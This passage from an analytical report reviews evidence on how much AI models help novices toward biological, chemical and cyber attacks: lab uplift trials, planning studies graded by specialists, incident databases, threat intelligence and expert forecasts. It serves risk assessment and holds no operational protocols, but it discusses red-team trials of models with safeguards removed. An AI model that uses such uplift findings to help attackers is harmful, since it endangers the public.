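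For biology, the paper proposes a threshold based on the ratio of the estimated overall success rate with AI to the rate without it. Companies would have to act if simulations gave at least a 10% chance that this ratio exceeded a set level, such as 2, and if the uplift came mainly from acquisition, formulation and delivery. The proposal focuses on the right gap in the evidence, but nobody can apply it yet because the expert estimates it needs for those three stages don't exist. The result would also depend heavily on how uncertain the experts were. Even if their best guess was a ratio of 1.2, a wide enough range could exceed 2.

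## What human trials, incident records and expert surveys can inform

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers in a laboratory. One of the researchers who set out to test this describes the problem in a post for METR (2026).

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

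*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people near Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. Three tasks formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

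In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

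Other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the stage. On a cell-culture task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates on that task were 80% with AI and 63% without, a significant difference.

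After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model and the data, the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

Extortion is unrelated to laboratory work, but applying this range to the hardest step of the extortion attack shows how much uncertainty it leaves. Yearly harm would be $142 million, with a range from $74 million to $262 million, so AI could prevent a quarter of the harm or more than double it. The top figure is impossible, because harm would rise only to $250 million if that step were certain to succeed. Analysts therefore can't safely apply a ratio from one task to another with a different success rate.

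They also can't multiply the typical ratio once for each task. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give 2.9, but the researchers' estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). AI helped most with cell culture, which over half the participants could complete without AI. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, and slightly fewer participants finished with AI than without it.

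The trial narrows the range of plausible effects more in percentage points than as a ratio. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on the core sequence, calculated from the published counts, runs from 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Righetti, who also co-authored the trial, built his main bioterrorism scenario on a rise of 10 points among science graduates. The trial is evidence against a rise that large for the participants and models it tested.

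A much smaller rise could still matter. If AI lifted the share of science graduates who could make the virus from 1% to 4%, Righetti's other central values would imply about 200,000 more capable people and 6 more attempts per thousand years, compared with his estimate of 8.7 for everyone today. A trial of this size would probably fail to detect a rise of 3 percentage points.

### From trial participants to attackers

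A trial measures how often its participants succeed at the tasks they attempt, with the time and AI systems they have. An analyst who applies the result to attackers has to adjust for differences in the people, tasks, time and AI systems.

Most of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. They may be more competent than the typical lone attacker, or less determined. The trial included no experienced biologists, who account for about 70% of the attempts in Righetti's estimates for today. An AI system that failed to help novices could still speed up people who already know how to work in a laboratory.

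The 39 sessions of four hours each come to 156 hours, about a month of full-time work. Participants weren't allowed to study at home or ask other people for help, and an attacker might do both. But they received hourly pay, which probably helps explain why 84% attended at least 35 sessions. Many would-be attackers would give up sooner, so the trial's success rate applies only to those who persist.

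Newer models may help more, and so may the same models when users have more practice. Participants had four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and those who used AI more did no better at the cell-culture task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows movements better than text does.

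The researchers also provided an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, so participants didn't have to acquire or set up anything. They did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. In Righetti's model, the result is evidence about the share of people who could make the virus in a working laboratory, but not about the next parameter, the share of those people who would also succeed in the real world.

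Control groups without AI are becoming hard to find, but this trial largely kept one by blocking AI tools on the participants' devices and network. Only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI occasionally.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows the problems of a smaller trial. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees a harmless three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed it, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may explain some of the successes.

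Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise AI has little room to improve the results. But when Hong and colleagues ran a trial with a task that hard, only 4 participants succeeded in one group and 5 in the other, too few to show much about the effect of AI. Romero-Severson's group would not aim for statistical significance, and would instead record in detail where people get stuck and how they use AI. Those records would help an analyst decide which parameter to change, but not how much to change it.

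They also want each trial to start from an explicit description of the attacker, including skills, motives and resources. Risk modelers have to make the same choices about the attacker, so this would make the trial results much easier to use in their models.

### Trials on computers and on paper

AI helps novices far more when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, the novices with AI also outscored the experts.

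Both trials used models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain most of the difference between 4.16 and 1.42. The kind of task is a more likely reason. But Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies, and here 4.16 describes the accuracy of answers while 1.42 describes the completion of physical work. An analyst could use 4.16 as a sign that AI helps people find and apply information, but it would be a mistake to multiply the success rate of a laboratory step by it.

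AI models alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices were failing to get, recognise or accept some of the models' best answers. A benchmark score used in a risk model can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with AI today, and a trial result can understate what a novice might achieve after more practice.

In other studies, people plan an attack and specialists grade the plans. RAND published one in 2024 that had 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. If AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one RAND found between the grades of teams with and without AI would occur by chance 64% of the time. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it was small and the models are old.

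The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a planning trial that Anthropic ran in 2025 with 8 to 10 people per group. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Users of Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and users of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The institute's comparison of seven developers lists no human uplift trials for the other six.

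A plan with most of the right elements may still fail because one is missing, so a score 2.53 times as high does not mean a plan is 2.53 times as likely to work.

Anthropic also included two human uplift trials in its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that assessment, participants in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Opus 4.6, and none produced a complete protocol.

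If any critical failure ruins a plan and failures occur independently at these average rates, the chance of having none would be e<sup>−6.6</sup>, or about 1 in 735, with the older model and e<sup>−4.3</sup>, or about 1 in 74, with the newer one. Success would be about ten times as likely with the newer model, although a small trial would probably produce no successes with either. But the same averages could also arise if the remaining failures are the ones that AI can't fix, in which case the chance of success might not have changed at all.

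Nobody carries out the plans in these studies, so the results depend on the graders' judgement. The same was true of Reflection's small trial of Beam. Developers still rely heavily on such exercises. In an outside review of Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR finds that the company based most of its judgement on what experts and non-experts failed to achieve with the model.

### Technical and operational help

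The largest planning study separates scientific help from operational help, which an overall score would combine. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) scenarios. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon at the time. Technical specialists judged the science in each plan, and operational specialists judged matters such as the chance that the police would intervene. The graders didn't know which plans people had written with AI.

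Some participants planned without AI, some planned with it from the start, and some planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. The researchers could therefore measure how much AI helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one. They counted uplift as material only if at least one measure improved significantly, and by at least 10% of its scale, in both comparisons.

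Only the radiological plans met this criterion. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and in a repeat test no uplift exceeded the threshold. AI gave no detectable technical help with the chemical plans, but its operational help with revising them came close to the threshold. The biological plans showed the least uplift.

Technical and operational help can therefore differ, so a risk model needs a separate parameter for each. Righetti's model has both parameters, but he assumes that the share of capable people who succeed in the real world stays the same in his AI scenario. A laboratory trial can't test that assumption. The chemical result also suggests that a test of scientific help alone could miss an AI model that mainly helps attackers avoid mistakes outside the laboratory.

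The 10% rule is better suited to deciding when to look more closely than to setting a parameter. On a scale from 0% to 100%, it counts a rise as material only if the rise is at least 10 percentage points. If AI raised a plan's chance of success from 3% to 6%, expected harm would double, but the rise would not count as material.

The experts' estimates of success are also very uncertain. For the biological plans that participants wrote or revised with AI, technical specialists put the average chance of successful delivery at 7%, and operational specialists put it at 25%. Both groups judged the whole plan, so the two figures estimate the same probability. Multiplying them as if they covered separate steps would wrongly give less than 2%.

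### Incident records and threat intelligence

Trial participants have agreed to do a task, so their results provide no evidence of how many people want to attack. The main evidence for this number comes from records of past attacks and plots, and from threat intelligence, the information that companies and governments collect about attackers' activities.

Gupta and colleagues use a database of plots by non-state groups and individuals. It gives these figures for plots with an apparent intent to release an agent:

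| Type of plot | Known plots | Ended in use of the agent | With 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Incident records contain real outcomes, which planning studies cannot provide, and could help an analyst check whether estimated success rates are plausible. They include no biological attack with 100 casualties, but that does not rule out a success rate of a few percent. If each plot had a 3.3% chance of causing that many casualties, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 89 plots.

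The records also miss plots that failed before anyone noticed. Suppose the database includes all 23 biological plots that ended in use, but only half of those that didn't. The 66 recorded plots that didn't end in use would then stand for 132, making the true total 155. The share that ended in use would be 15% instead of 26%.

Undercounting failed attempts doesn't affect the baseline, because 89 attempts at a 26% success rate and 155 at 15% both give about 23 uses. But it makes the analyst underestimate the uplift. If AI turned a quarter of the failures into successes, the analyst would expect about 17 more uses based on the 66 recorded failures, while the true increase, based on all 132 failures, would be 33.

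Willingness is even harder to estimate, because analysts have to divide the number of attempts by the number of people able to make them. If records show one attempt a year and 100,000 people are capable, willingness is 10 per million per year. If there are really three attempts a year and only 50,000 capable people, it is 60 per million. Some recorded plotters also had no realistic chance of success, so they don't belong in an estimate of how willing capable people are.

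For cyberattacks, threat intelligence can show which groups use AI and what they use it for. Anthropic could describe the GTG-1002 campaign in detail because the attackers used its own service. A company can't observe attackers who use open-weight models in this way, and it may miss some who use its own service. Suppose 100 groups misuse a service every year. If the company catches 20 of them one year and 30 the next because its detection has improved, the number of groups it reports will rise by 50% even though the number misusing the service has not changed.

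AI's contribution is also hard to establish. An AI company may see what an attacker asked for without learning whether the attack worked, and the victim may never learn which tools the attacker used. Even good records of AI use don't measure uplift. If 60% of extortionists use AI, but only to correct the grammar in messages they would have sent anyway, AI may add no harm.

Analysts can better estimate AI's effect on the number of attempts by comparing two similar crimes, only one of which AI makes easier. Suppose attempts at the crime AI makes easier rise by 40% and attempts at the other rise by 25%. If both would have grown at the same rate without AI, then AI multiplied attempts at the first by 1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12. This assumption is hard to verify, especially if criminals switch from one crime to the other, but attributing the whole 40% rise to AI requires a stronger one.

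### Expert surveys

Surveys can cover any parameter, including those that nobody can observe. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

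The experts first estimated the overall risk, then estimated it again supposing that AI had reached one of 13 levels of capability. They also judged two sets of countermeasures. The table gives their median answers.

| Situation | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
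| The same, with safeguards on AI and compulsory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The 0.3% risk already includes the possibility that AI would reach the level shown by the test result, so the fivefold difference between the first two rows understates how much reaching that level would raise the risk. If an expert gave that possibility a 10% chance, the risk without it would have to be about 0.17%, because 10% × 1.5% + 90% × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%. The risk would then be about nine times as high if AI reached that level as if it did not.

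The tested skill may not account for the whole difference either. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists soon may also imagine faster progress in everything else. The expert's answer is then a forecast for a world with more capable AI in general, so an analyst shouldn't enter it in a risk model as the uplift from one ability.

Most participants expected AI to reach the level in the second row after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that o3 had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a risk of 1.5% a year.

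Later forecasters didn't accept that figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although they were asked about a slightly broader range of outcomes. The two surveys had different participants, so the comparison is rough. One plausible explanation is that people thought passing the test mattered less once AI had done it.

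The same 77 people predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' trial before they saw them.

| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were furthest from the result, although the groups were small and this was only one trial. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult questions and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory. An analyst who asks experts to convert a benchmark score into a success rate should expect them to overestimate AI's help.

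After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 5% of the internet group succeeded. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group also succeeded and 0.7% if 25% did, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimate.

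Righetti's model produces a similar estimate. Raising only the laboratory success rate of science graduates, from 1% to 5%, increases the total number of attempts from 8.7 to 16.6 per thousand years. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but Righetti counts only attacks by individuals and small groups, whereas the forecasters' "human-caused" outbreaks include laboratory accidents.

That definition also affects how an analyst should use the ratio. Suppose 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% came from accidents that AI didn't affect. A rise to 0.7% would then mean the risk from attacks had tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

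### Which evidence informs which parameter

In the next table, "direct" evidence measures the parameter itself, at least for some people, AI systems or attacks. With "indirect" evidence, the analyst needs a further assumption to estimate the parameter.

| Parameter | Benchmarks and agent tests | Hands-on trials | Planning studies | Incident records | Threat intelligence | Expert surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
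| People able to attack | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Willingness | None | None | None | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Attempts per actor | Indirect | Indirect | None | Direct | Direct | Indirect |
| Success at a step | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Preparation time and cost | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
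| New routes | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Direct | Direct | Indirect |
| Harm per success | Indirect | None | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |

Benchmarks and agent tests are direct evidence about a step in an attack only when an AI agent carries out the whole step against a realistic target. If a person has to follow the AI's advice, the evidence is indirect, so these tests suit many cyberattacks better than biological attacks. The same condition applies to evidence about a step's time and cost.

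Hands-on trials measure the share of participants who succeed at the tested tasks, so they are direct evidence about those tasks. To estimate how many people could carry out an attack, the analyst also has to assume that millions of other people resemble the participants, and that those who succeed at the tested tasks could do the rest of the attack.

The "direct" entries for incident records and threat intelligence refer to attacks that somebody noticed. These sources describe attempts and damage much better than they describe AI's effect on them. They also reveal new routes late, because an attacker has to use a route before anyone can record it. An agent test could reveal a new route earlier if it covered every step under realistic conditions.

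Planning studies count as indirect evidence on harm because graders estimate whether a plan would cause mass casualties. Someone who distrusts such judgements could reasonably enter "none" in the table instead. Expert surveys are always indirect evidence, even when experts estimate the exact number used in the model. They are the only source in the table that can provide estimates of how AI changes attackers' willingness without waiting for attacks, but nobody has tested those estimates in a trial, as Hong and colleagues did with forecasts of laboratory success.
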